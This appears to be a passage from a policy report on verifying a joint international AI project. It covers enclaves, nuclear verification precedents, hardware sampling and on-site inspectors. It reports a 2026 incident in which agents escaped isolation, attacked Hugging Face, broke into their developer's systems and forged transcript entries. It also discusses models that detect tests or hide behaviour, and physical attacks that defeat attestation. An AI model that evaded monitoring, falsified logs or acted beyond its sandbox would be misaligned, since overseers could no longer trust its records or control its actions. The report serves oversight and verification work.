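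Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make it safer to test models with dangerous hacking skills, because an enclave would halt if the model tried to change its own software or weights. That would work only if the enclave kept measuring itself while the model ran. The procedure they describe hashes each layer as it loads, so it would not detect changes the model made afterward.

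The enclave's report links the test result to the committed weights, which gives members strong evidence of which model was tested. Serving the model from enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, would extend this assurance to everyday use. The same enclaves that guard the host's weights could also stop the host from reading the members' questions. A whitepaper by Anthropic describes how an AI service can use enclaves to protect its users' data, the model, or both.

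In an audit for hidden behaviour, the main benefit of an enclave is that it keeps the questions secret, so the host cannot train the model to pass them. Secrecy does not help if the questions miss the trigger, and the model may still recognise a test from the style of the questions. The trial with GLM-5.1 suggests that auditors could also use enclaves to search the model's internals. This would put members in a better position than querying the model alone, provided that the output limits left them room to investigate.

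An enclave does little to help auditors answer the questions of use and completeness, because it provides evidence only about what runs inside it. Elsewhere, the host's ministries could still query a copy of the model, and the host could train a stronger one.

Enclaves also do not guarantee that members can continue auditing the model. The procedure lets whoever starts the enclave switch it off, and even if a member started it, the host could unplug the machines. Members would still have the signed results of earlier audits, which they could check without the host's help.

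## Equipment that both host and members can trust

An enclave that runs an audit produces evidence about the host, but it sits in the host's building, where the host could tamper with it. The members must still be able to trust its reports. Because the enclave runs the members' software, the host must also be able to trust that it leaks nothing beyond the agreed results.

Steps that satisfy one side tend to worry the other. A member that could open the machine at will could check it thoroughly, but might also find parts of the weights in its memory. A host that could open it to look for leaks could also alter it. American, Russian and international experts faced this problem when they designed instruments for checking plutonium from nuclear weapons. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, called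 the two requirements "seemingly in opposition to each other".

### One government over the chip maker and the host

The host's demand is easier to meet because the host controls the building and can limit what leaves through the network cables. The members depend on the chip's signature, which Trask and colleagues consider reliable unless the machine's operator and the chip's manufacturer collude. Most cloud customers can accept that condition because the operator and the manufacturer are separate companies, and either would lose business if a customer caught it cheating.

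The condition would be much weaker if the US hosted the joint project. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies, so one government could give orders to both the operator and the leading makers of enclave chips. Baker and colleagues plan for such a case, in which a government coordinates the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against an outside inspector. Such coordination rules out many of the usual ways of gaining assurance, which rely on trusting at least one of these parties. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this scenario differs from the threats they normally study.

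The manufacturer has this power because it decides which signing keys count as genuine. If it certified a key and gave it to the host, the host could sign reports about software that no enclave was running, and the reports would pass every check the members made. NVIDIA also runs the services that check its GPUs' reports, supply the expected values and confirm that certificates are still valid. Members could check the reports themselves, but the certificates would still come from NVIDIA. Members would also find the system hard to study. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), its only open-source component is the kernel module, a piece of driver software, and the paper had to rely on informed speculation about some of the other parts.

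The host may not need the manufacturer's help. Academic work since 2025 has shown that someone with physical control of a machine can defeat its attestation. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reports that this applies to the enclaves industry relies on most, which come from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. AMD said in an October 2025 security notice that it planned no fix, because its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel said the same day that it still considered such attacks out of scope, according to *TEE.fail* (2025).

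That position is reasonable for a cloud service, whose customers usually trust the operator to guard its own buildings, but in a joint project the operator is the party under suspicion. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, so fixing one would usually mean replacing the chips, which would be slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $120 billion. The UK, which would be a founder under MacAskill's plan, still treats the problem as a research question. The government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked companies and universities how to prove that a system is running approved hardware, software and weights, and how to make enclaves withstand more kinds of attack.

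Members could reduce the risk of collusion by putting the audit machine in a different country from the chip's manufacturer. Under MacAskill's plan, half of the project's computing power would be outside the US, so an enclave in Japan might run the tests on American chips. To falsify a report, the two governments would then have to cooperate, or Japan would have to physically tamper with the machine. But Japan would physically control a machine that held the weights, which the US would dislike for the same reason that Japan dislikes an American site. The audit would also cover only the copy in Japan.

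### The Trilateral Initiative

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the US and Russia worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries wanted to place plutonium and enriched uranium from their weapons programmes under permanent IAEA monitoring, including parts whose shape and composition were still secret. *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (Shea, 2001) describes how the three parties considered every available measurement method and concluded that each one could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

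They settled on an information barrier, a sealed system that makes a full measurement but shows the inspector only whether the object passes each agreed test. The three tests for plutonium were whether the object contained plutonium, whether it had less than one tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons material, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

Langner and colleagues describe a specification that kept the device as simple as possible, leaving fewer places to hide a leak or a trick. Its software would be stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and the secret data in memory that loses its contents without power. The device would have no hard drives, and the operator could control it only with a few switches. Shielding would block signals in both directions. If anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit would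 cut the power, erasing the data.

The device also had an open mode, in which inspectors could see all the data from unclassified samples. The power supply was the only direct link between the circuits that controlled the mode and the measuring equipment. The equipment therefore could not be rigged to give false results only in secret mode, so a correct result on a known sample gave inspectors some reason to believe the results on secret ones.

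Even so, the members' side of the problem proved harder than the host's. Shea reports that each instrument would have to come from the inspected state, whose security officials would certify that it leaked nothing. The IAEA then had to satisfy itself that the instrument gave true readings, which he called its most challenging task. It could test the instrument with samples designed to pass or fail, but these could not closely resemble the weapon parts, whose composition was secret.

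Secrecy also made the devices harder to maintain. Two American prototypes, demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available. Langner and colleagues suggested showing error codes only to the host, through a one-way connection that would reassure inspectors that the host was not using the display to tamper with the device. An audit enclave would need a similar arrangement, because an engineer who logs in to fix a crash could also change the software.

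The three parties had agreed on a method, but the project ended before any inspector had to rely on a device built by the inspected state when checking real weapons material. *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea's later retrospective, quotes the final report, which found no technical problem that would prevent IAEA verification. Shea blames the project's end mainly on the Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors. Scientists continued the work and demonstrated another prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the draft legal agreement could still serve as a basis for future ones.

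### The UK and Norway build one together

The UK, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, started designing an information barrier together in 2007. According to a paper from the UK government's arms control programme, the team began with cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium, so that it could discuss every technical detail without spreading weapons knowledge. The first double-blind AI trial used GPT-2 for the same purpose.

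*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes a portable, battery-powered device made from standard commercial parts. It checks only whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeds a threshold. The team tested it in Scotland in 2012 on several hundred grams of plutonium at a time, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in two versions to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One used a high-level language, which is easy for people to read but has to be translated for the machine by a separate program, a compiler. The other used assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions.

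Designing the detector jointly did not remove every doubt. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegian inspectors visited a mock weapons site in the UK and tried to plan how they would use such a detector there. The hosts withheld details of the building and of the container that would hold the warhead, so the inspectors could not rule out the hosts faking the reading from outside the device, and they left without a suitable plan. In 2015, Norway and the UK still described their device as a research tool that would be difficult to use in real inspections.

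They also noted that allies may trust each other yet have little confidence that either would notice if the other's conduct changed. Norway and the UK were close allies, but they aimed to build a device that would be reliable whether or not they stayed friendly.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a warhead test that needs no information barrier, because nobody records the secret data. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of such proofs, describes a version with photographic film.

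Suppose the inspectors have accepted one warhead as genuine and want to know whether a second has the same design. The host secretly prepares two films, each exposed with the negative image of a genuine warhead, and seals them in boxes. The inspectors decide at random which box goes behind which warhead. Radiation passes through each warhead and adds the positive image to the negative one. If the warheads match, both films come out a uniform grey. The inspectors knew in advance that an honest test would produce this result, so they learn nothing about the design from the films.

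If the second warhead is a fake, the host could prepare one film to match it, but cannot control which warhead each film is used on. The inspectors have a 50% chance of putting the films the wrong way round and seeing a pattern. After ten rounds with fresh films, the host's chance of avoiding detection every time is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

The original proposal relied on calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) then tested the method in an experiment on objects other than warheads. The method avoids the software and electronics that inspectors would otherwise have had to authenticate. However, it shows only that two objects match, so verification depends on the warhead used as the reference being genuine.

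### What carries over to AI

AI models are easier to compare than warheads, because members can check the hashes of two files and need no films. As with warheads, though, members cannot be sure they started from the right item, because matching hashes do not show that the host's ministries use the declared file.

Some features of the nuclear instruments, such as one-way outputs and automatic erasure, would suit an audit enclave directly. Members could also copy the use of test samples by running an openly available model with a known hidden behaviour through the same device. If the device passed that model, they would know that the device or their test was faulty. The device should receive no signal that distinguishes the sample from the real model.

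Small leaks are less dangerous for the host than for a nuclear state. A few numbers describe the isotopic composition of a warhead's plutonium, so a leak of a few bytes could reveal it, whereas a few bytes from a terabyte of weights are worthless to a thief. Small leaks could still reveal the host's shorter secrets, such as the model's architecture.

Members would find an AI model harder to inspect than plutonium. Plutonium emits radiation that reveals its composition, and a host cannot train it to behave differently during an inspection. A model's answers depend on the questions, and the model may recognise a test. States could also agree on a ratio of isotopes that identifies weapons plutonium, but no comparable number shows that a model is free of secret loyalties. A yes-or-no result can therefore confirm a model's identity, but it cannot show that the model has no hidden behaviour.

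Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that inspectors must accept some uncertainty because no state will let them open a warhead and compare it with the design. By contrast, software in an enclave can read every weight of a model and report only a result, without showing the model to anyone. But researchers do not yet understand what the weights mean well enough for this check to be conclusive.

An enclave is also far more complicated than a plutonium detector. Baker and colleagues note that Linux, a widely used operating system, has millions of lines of code, and that people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. They think a system built only for verification could be much smaller. Some versions of the hypervisor, the software that keeps programs on one machine apart, already have only tens of thousands of lines, which auditors can realistically examine.

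The Trilateral Initiative also tolerated small errors that an AI project could not. Shea reports that its members chose how many containers to check on the premise that diverting about 1% of the monitored material could signal a strategic change. If 10 of 1,000 containers were false, inspectors would need to check about 260 to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. In an AI audit, a single rigged machine could falsify the result.

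### Joint design and open hardware

Members could rely less on enclave chips by keeping the checking equipment separate from the chips that run the model. Baker and colleagues present both this option and checks built into the AI chips, which would give the clearest view of what those chips compute. But chip makers often sacrifice security for speed and early release, whereas a device built only for verification can be slower and simpler. It might be a sensor that records the computers' power use, or a small computer that reruns a sample of their work. All parties would use the same design, which should be simple and open for anyone to examine. They might also develop it together, as Norway and the UK did.

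A published design is useful only if the finished device matches it. A laboratory can check a chip by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, and it is slow because modern chips have up to 100 layers. The laboratory can save time by examining only the part responsible for security, or by using several copies of the chip and going straight to a different layer in each. Members could also send observers to the factory.

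Open designs require the chip's maker to reveal valuable secrets, but Baker and colleagues think the loss may be smaller than it seems because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' chip technology. They also suggest buying equipment for the members' side from suppliers the members trust, or running the same calculation on devices from several suppliers. The second method reveals a rigged device unless the suppliers have coordinated.

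Members may distrust the cryptography as well as the hardware. The prototype in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) tracks warheads through cryptographic commitments. It combines hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST, because the parties may not trust each other's standards. A joint AI project could publish two hashes of the weights, made with functions from different countries, so that a forger would have to defeat both.

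*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious approach, attaching devices to the AI chips themselves. The devices would act as a trusted third party, verifying compliance and enforcing the rules without revealing secrets. Their enclosures would have to withstand tampering by a determined state, and building such enclosures is a difficult research problem. If the devices could also shut chips down, a host might fear them as much as theft.

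### Seals and shared custody

A device that was trustworthy on delivery can be tampered with later. A tamper-evident seal shows damage if anyone opens the enclosure, though it does not prevent tampering. Members have to return to check the seals, and Baker and colleagues suggest routinely inspecting a random sample of enclosures. Norway and the UK found that authenticating equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then guarding it was elaborate and time-consuming.

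Baker and colleagues' "trusted cluster" is a small group of computers in a room within a room. The members supply the computers, run them and secure the inner room, so the host cannot alter them. The host controls the outer room, searches people for storage devices as they leave, blocks radio signals and limits how much data can leave.

This arrangement relies less on chip makers than an enclave does, because the members can buy the machines themselves and keep the host away from them. But it is riskier for the host, which would load its weights onto machines that another state operates. One portable drive that got past the outer room would be enough to lose the model. Baker and colleagues admit that someone might bribe a guard, but point out that an AI developer already takes this risk in its own data centres. The host might accept the room if its own staff watched the members' operators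 and no machine ever left the building.

### Choosing devices at random

Taking a chip apart makes it unusable, so members can't inspect the exact devices they will rely on this way. They can instead order more chips than they need and dismantle a random sample. They should choose the sample after delivery, once the host can no longer reach the chips, because a host that knew the choice in advance could rig only the chips that members would keep.

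Suppose the host delivers ten identical-looking devices and the members dismantle five, chosen at random. There are 252 ways to choose the five. If the host has rigged three devices, all three go undetected only if the members choose all five from the seven unaltered ones. This can happen in 21 ways, so the probability is 21/252, or about 8%. A single rigged device would go undetected in 126 of the 252 cases, or 50%.

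The members then pick one of the remaining five devices at random for the audit. The last column below gives the chance that the host's plan succeeds completely, meaning that nobody detects a rigged device and the members pick a rigged one for the audit.

| Rigged devices out of ten | Chance that all escape dismantling | Chance that a rigged one then does the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
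| 2 | 22% | 9% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% |
| 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The host does best by rigging one device, which gives it a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of exposure. If members picked one of the ten devices and dismantled none, their risk would still be 10%, but a host that failed would lose nothing.

Members can do much better by running the same audit on all five remaining devices and comparing the results. A rigged device would give different results from the untampered ones, so the host would have to rig all five to avoid detection, and the chance that none of those five would be dismantled is 1 in 252. The devices would need identical software and settings, because rounding differences could otherwise look like tampering.

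The host cannot use this comparison to protect its secrets. It can also dismantle five devices at random to check whether the members have hidden a transmitter in one, but it would miss a single bad device half the time, and one is enough to leak the weights. The host therefore has to rely mainly on controlling what leaves the room.

Random selection would be cheap by the standards of a joint project. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 H100s, so five sets would contain 65 GPUs. At the $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues assume, dismantling them would destroy about $2 million worth of equipment, and the laboratory work would add to the cost. The members would have to examine every chip in a set, since the host might have altered only one.

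The calculation assumes that an examiner always recognises a rigged device. If a single rigged device had a 60% chance of going unnoticed in the laboratory, its overall chance of escaping detection would rise from 50% to 80%. Dismantling also reveals only departures from the agreed design. A weakness in the design would be present in all ten devices, so the remaining five would give matching but wrong results.

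## National inspectors on site

Members could send government inspectors to work inside the host's buildings and report to their own governments. An audit device measures only what its designers connected it to, but an inspector can notice a server room that is missing from the site plan, or ask an engineer why last month's training run stopped for three days. As far as is publicly known, no state has admitted another state's inspectors to a guarded AI project. The evidence comes instead from a British centre that examined Huawei's products, from weapons treaties, and from the outside investigators whom AI companies have begun to let in.

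### Residents, scheduled visits and challenge inspections

Resident inspectors have an office on the site and work there all year. They learn the normal routine, which helps them notice departures from it. A scheduled visit brings a larger team on a date agreed in advance. It suits work that needs preparation, such as reviewing a new model before release, but it gives the host time to hide or fix problems. In a challenge inspection, a member that suspects something specific demands access at short notice to a place it chooses.

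Uranium enrichment plants receive both scheduled and surprise inspections. The centrifuge designs are secret, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how the pipes connect them. Under an arrangement that the main countries with the technology agreed to in 1983, IAEA inspectors can enter a centrifuge hall unannounced four to twelve times a year, usually within about two hours of asking and along an agreed route.

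If the host of an AI project runs a forbidden job for 30 days each year, one visit on a random day has about an 8% chance of falling on one of those days. The chance that at least one visit does so rises to about 29% with four visits and 64% with twelve. These figures overstate the chance of catching the job, because an operator can stop it in seconds and start a permitted one before the inspectors enter, whereas changing the pipes in a centrifuge hall is slow. Surprise visits are useful only if the job leaves traces that the operator cannot erase in time, such as logs whose hashes the members already hold.

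Short-notice inspections work better for finding buildings and equipment, because a host could not empty a hall full of processors in two hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the US and China that would halt the most dangerous AI research. The paper lists challenge inspections among the ways to find AI chips, along with supply-chain records, power monitoring and whistleblowers. In a joint project, members would mostly want challenge inspections of sites outside the project's perimeter, because a host that trained a second model would have little reason to do it near the resident inspectors' office.

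### What inspectors could read, and what they could remember

A 100-page notebook holds roughly 200 KB of handwritten text. Copying a terabyte of weights by hand would take at least five million notebooks, so inspectors endanger the weights only if they smuggle in a device. Handwritten notes could still leak the recipe for the model, since its most valuable parts could fit on a few pages.

| What inspectors examine | What it could show the members | What could leave in a memory or a notebook |
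|---|---|---|
| Training records | Which data and code the host says produced the model, and any examples that would plant a loyalty | The mixture of data and the settings that made training work |
| Logs of use | Which ministries use which version, and with which safeguards off | Users' names and the subjects of their work |
| Staff interviews | Gaps between written rules and practice, and projects missing from the declarations | Which approaches failed, and which engineers are worth recruiting |
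| Compute accounts | Undeclared training runs above a certain size | The project's total capacity and its priorities |
| Internals, viewed on the project's own machines | Signs of hidden behaviour, or that the model recognises tests | The architecture, and ways around the safeguards |

Compute accounts are the most important of these for judging completeness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute accounting" to mean tracking how a developer used its processors, to check that it used them as described and to reduce the chance of a large undisclosed run. Inspectors could check logged work against purchase records and what staff say they were working on, as well as against measured computing.

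Suppose the site has 100,000 processors, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, for a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year. If the accounts balance to within 5%, about 6 × 10²⁵ operations could be missing without being noticed. A secret run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit that MacAskill's plan sets for training outside the project, would be detected at once. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether, would go undetected because it would use less than 0.1% of the site's yearly capacity. A short round of extra training that changed the audited model's behaviour would also go undetected.

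Even a computing job too small for meters to detect needs people to set it up, so inspectors may learn of it by interviewing engineers one at a time, without a manager present. These interviews would be of little use unless the host country's own law protected staff who answered honestly.

### How much confidence an auditor's presence buys

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four assurance levels. At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks querying several versions of a model and takes most of the company's statements on trust. Audits at the next level last months and add grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. These auditors can catch negligence and selectively reported results, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them.

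The third level gives auditors several years of continuous oversight, white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any area of concern. They could detect most concealment, including large undeclared runs if the compute accounts are good enough. Only the fourth level includes short-notice inspections of buildings, along with several independently chosen audit teams, destructive tests of sample hardware and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues want this level to withstand a well-funded cheat, and suggest it for agreements between states such as the US and China.

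A few scheduled visits a year would therefore give the members something like the second level, which assumes an honest host. Members who doubt the host's honesty need the upper two levels. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, but thought heavy investment might make the third possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027. They estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the upper levels would cost several million dollars a year. That is little for a project that pays for record-breaking training runs, so the obstacle is a lack of tools and people.

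The fourth level calls for several audit teams with no dependency common to all of them. A joint project could meet this requirement more easily than a company, because its members' governments could supply the teams without much effort. But teams that all used the same chips and software would share a weakness.

### Huawei's code in an English town

Britain had a comparable arrangement with a foreign supplier for years. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government, which was uneasy about Huawei equipment in the country's networks. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, approved its programme of work. Staff needed the same clearance as British intelligence officers, and recruits worked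 under escort until theirs arrived, typically after six months. Analysts did their core work only inside the centre's secure rooms.

The HCSEC Oversight Board, chaired by the head of the NCSC with a Huawei executive as deputy, reported to the government's national security adviser. The board assured the adviser in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that Britain had sufficiently reduced any risk from Huawei's role in critical networks. It could offer only limited assurance for 2017–18 in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*.

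The board kept that grade for 2019, and its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) explains why. The defects came from bad engineering. Huawei used old components, broke its own coding rules, and introduced another major flaw when it repaired one set of serious ones. It had promised to spend $2 billion on improving its methods, but a product that had already gone through that programme still had significant vulnerabilities. The analysts had not caught Huawei spying, and the NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

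The analysts also struggled to establish exactly what they were examining. Britain's four operators used five versions of one Huawei 5G base station, and each operator's code needed its own analysis. By the end of 2019 the centre had confirmed for eight product builds that the software in British networks came from the code it had read. But each confirmation took a special effort from Huawei, and the NCSC doubted that the effort would last. A joint project could have the same trouble if it kept different versions of the model for different ministries. Members could require that everyone, including the host's own ministries, use one version, and that any exception be audited separately.

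The inspections were still useful. The board said it could give even limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood. In 2019 the analysts found critical flaws in broadband equipment, operators took emergency measures, and the NCSC made Huawei rewrite the code. The centre's staff of about 40 examined 42 products that year and sent their findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In one case of national significance, the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect itself first. A member's inspectors would want the same right to delay disclosure.

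In 2019 the US put Huawei on a trade blacklist that also covered the centre, which delayed some of its testing tools. Huawei moved the centre into a separate company in November 2020 to keep it running. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) also describes a dispute over a contract, which in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board insisted that nothing should constrain that choice. The accountants who audited the centre's independence found that Huawei had filled six of nine hardware requests late, though the board saw no harm to the work.

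Britain had two advantages that the members would lack. The centre was in Britain, so Huawei could not keep the inspectors out of the country. Huawei also had more to lose than a host that already has the members' money, because it wanted to keep selling to British operators and the NCSC could advise them to stop buying. The NCSC did so for some products in July 2020, when new US trade rules threatened its ability to vouch for them.

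### Covering up what inspectors need not see

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the best-developed rules for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. Any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. Only the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters vote, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

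Once the inspectors are on site, the state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a listed substance is present. In sensitive areas, it may ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

Most of this would work in a data centre. Inspectors could choose 20 of 200 server rooms at random. If ten rooms held undeclared work, they would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one. They would then need to see the job list for that room, because a rack of processors looks the same whatever it is running. The convention's timetable would not work, because the state has 12 hours' warning before the team reaches the country and can then take up to 108 hours to admit it to the site. A host would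 have to freeze its logs from the moment of the demand, in a form the members could check.

By the mid-2020s no state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Congress had also weakened the right to inspect by letting the president refuse challenge inspections in the US on national security grounds. Members of an AI project should therefore not rely on inspections that one of them has to request. They could instead use surprise visits chosen by lot, which would accuse nobody.

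Fear of exposing commercial secrets helped defeat a similar plan for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, random visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. Drug companies feared that inspectors would learn their production methods. The negotiations collapsed after the US rejected the draft in July 2001, saying it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making cheating easier to detect.

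The American objection that inspectors could not detect cheating applies to AI too, because a hall of processors can serve the public or train a secret model, just as much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The objection about secrets is harder to judge, since the protocol never came into force and nobody found out how much inspectors would have learned. The chemical industry had accepted managed access a few years earlier, but a glimpse of a chemical reactor gives a competitor only a hint, while a stolen microbe can be grown into unlimited copies. Model weights can also be copied, so managed access can protect an AI project only if inspectors never handle anything that could store them.

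### Outsiders inside AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test with thousands of AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, send in three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They spent six days on site over three visits, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they saw.

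The outside investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and private reasoning. They interviewed nine researchers and used about $400,000 of free computing for their analysis. But they could not query the main model, which ran about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could ask OpenAI for more data but could not take it from the company's systems themselves. The agreement limited them to seven questions and to dates that OpenAI had chosen. It excluded the cause of the behaviour in training, the quality of the safeguards and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account.

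The investigators found a good way to check whether the records were complete. They first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. When they objected that this set was too narrow, OpenAI added 1,196 from a broader search. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and checked whether the agent that wrote each one was in their set. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. National inspectors could test a host's records the same way, by taking a random sample from one source and looking for it in another.

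They also found that agents had forged small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts to make it appear that they had run a different command. METR saw only obvious attempts but could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector therefore has to consider whether the host or the model altered the logs, so the logs must come from a part of the system that the model cannot reach.

Most transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to summarise them. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. Members should bring their own model for such work, or at least one that the host did not train.

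METR's goal is a fuller investigation, in which, according to The Decoder, investigators would run every model involved, reconstruct what happened from complete transcripts and interview staff. This could take weeks or months. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to go further and install embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI soon followed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, letting them observe training and speak to staff. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how six companies promised at the White House at the end of that month to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary.

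Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, but Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group.

The companies and the evaluators then disagreed over who would decide what to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. The companies also discussed having employees watch the evaluators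 at work, and barring evaluators from working at a rival at the same time.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them attributed their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalising its contracts with assessors. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Interviews are among an inspector's best tools, and a few dismissals could make them useless.

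### Spies, friendly inspectors and refused names

The host's first objection will be that a national inspector reports to a foreign government and could spy for it. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An inspector at an AI project could secretly pass on the method for training the next model.

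Members could lower the risk by using a joint team that reported its findings to all of them and kept its notes on the premises. The host could search people at the door and remove secrets from reports, but it should not be able to change a conclusion. METR's report includes a useful safeguard against this, a statement at the front on whether the redactions removed anything important to the findings. Inspectors would still remember what they saw, so the host would have to accept that some of the recipe would leak in exchange for keeping the weights.

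Members have the opposite worry, that their inspectors will become too friendly with the host. Resident inspectors eat lunch with the people they inspect and depend on them for every document. METR's investigators described a milder form of this pressure. They wrote that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A treaty can remove some of the pressure by giving inspectors a right of access that the host cannot withdraw if they annoy it. Members should also pay their inspectors themselves, rotate them every year or two, and occasionally send a different team to repeat part of their work.

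Finding enough inspectors may be harder. The Huawei centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, and its board expected trouble hiring more because private employers wanted the same people. If eight members each kept five specialists at the site, they would need about as many people as the whole centre employed, all with rare knowledge of how large models are trained, and AI companies also compete for such people. Pooling helps here too, since one member might supply experts on data centres and another experts on biology. But each member would then rely on other states' inspectors for much of its information, which suits allies better than rivals.

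The host may also refuse particular inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to strike names from the list of inspectors, but only before it receives notice of an inspection. The IAEA's agreements also let states reject inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran used this right to remove about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. The removal broke no explicit rule, but the agency's head said it seriously affected the work.

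A host may have good reason to suspect an individual inspector, so a complete ban on refusals would be unrealistic. The treaty could allow each host a few refusals a year, require the member that sent the inspector to name a replacement within days, and send any dispute to the project's council. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies access without adequate justification. Members could likewise draw an adverse conclusion from repeated refusals.

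### How far inspectors answer the six questions

Inspectors are most useful for checking completeness, which is where enclaves help least. They can walk the site, reconcile the compute accounts and question staff separately. They would probably detect a rival model trained at the largest scale on the project's machines. Detecting a small run, or one at a secret site elsewhere, would still depend on a whistleblower or on intelligence.

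Resident inspectors are also the members' best way to check how the host uses the model. They could read the logs of what the host's ministries do with it and which filters they switch off. The host will resist this more than anything else, because those logs contain its own state secrets. A compromise would let inspectors see the version, the settings and the amount of computing for each job, but not the text. They could then learn, for example, that a ministry ran the model without safeguards for a week, but they would have to ask why.

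Inspectors alone are less able to confirm a model's identity, because a person cannot tell by looking which weights a processor has loaded. But they make the technical checks harder to fake, since they can choose which machine to check, watch the hashing and inspect the seals on the equipment.

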